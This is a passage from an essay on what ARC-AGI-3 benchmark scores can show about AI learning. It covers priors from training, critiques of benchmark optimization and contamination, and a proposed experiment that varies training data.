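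No score can show that learning works without a bias, because every model starts the test with its training, a network design people chose, and a harness people wrote. ARC Prize doesn't publish the environments behind its official scores, so a system is unlikely to have memorized the answers, but developers can still train models on similar games. In Chollet's terms, the scores measure skill but not most of the priors and earlier experience. A new model that outscores an older one may learn more efficiently, or it may have started with more relevant preparation.

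Landgrebe and Smith go further and reject rising benchmark scores as evidence for AGI, because developers optimize for the tests, training data can contain the answers, and some tests are badly constructed. These are good reasons to be cautious about any one benchmark, but they don't make every score meaningless. The poor results in March show that ARC-AGI-3 wasn't easy for models that already did well on many other tests.

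A score on ARC-AGI-3 also applies only to environments like the ones ARC Prize designs, where people can discover the goal in a reasonable time and a failed attempt does no lasting harm. A system could solve all of them and still do badly at running a business, where results take years to appear and some mistakes are irreversible.

A better test of learning alone would vary the system's training data. Researchers could train several versions of one model, leave games, puzzles or code out of the data for some of them, and compare how many actions each version needs in new environments. If the versions trained without that material needed far more actions, most of the useful bias would have come from data about similar problems. If they needed about the same number, the bias would be broader, and the case for a general learner would be stronger.
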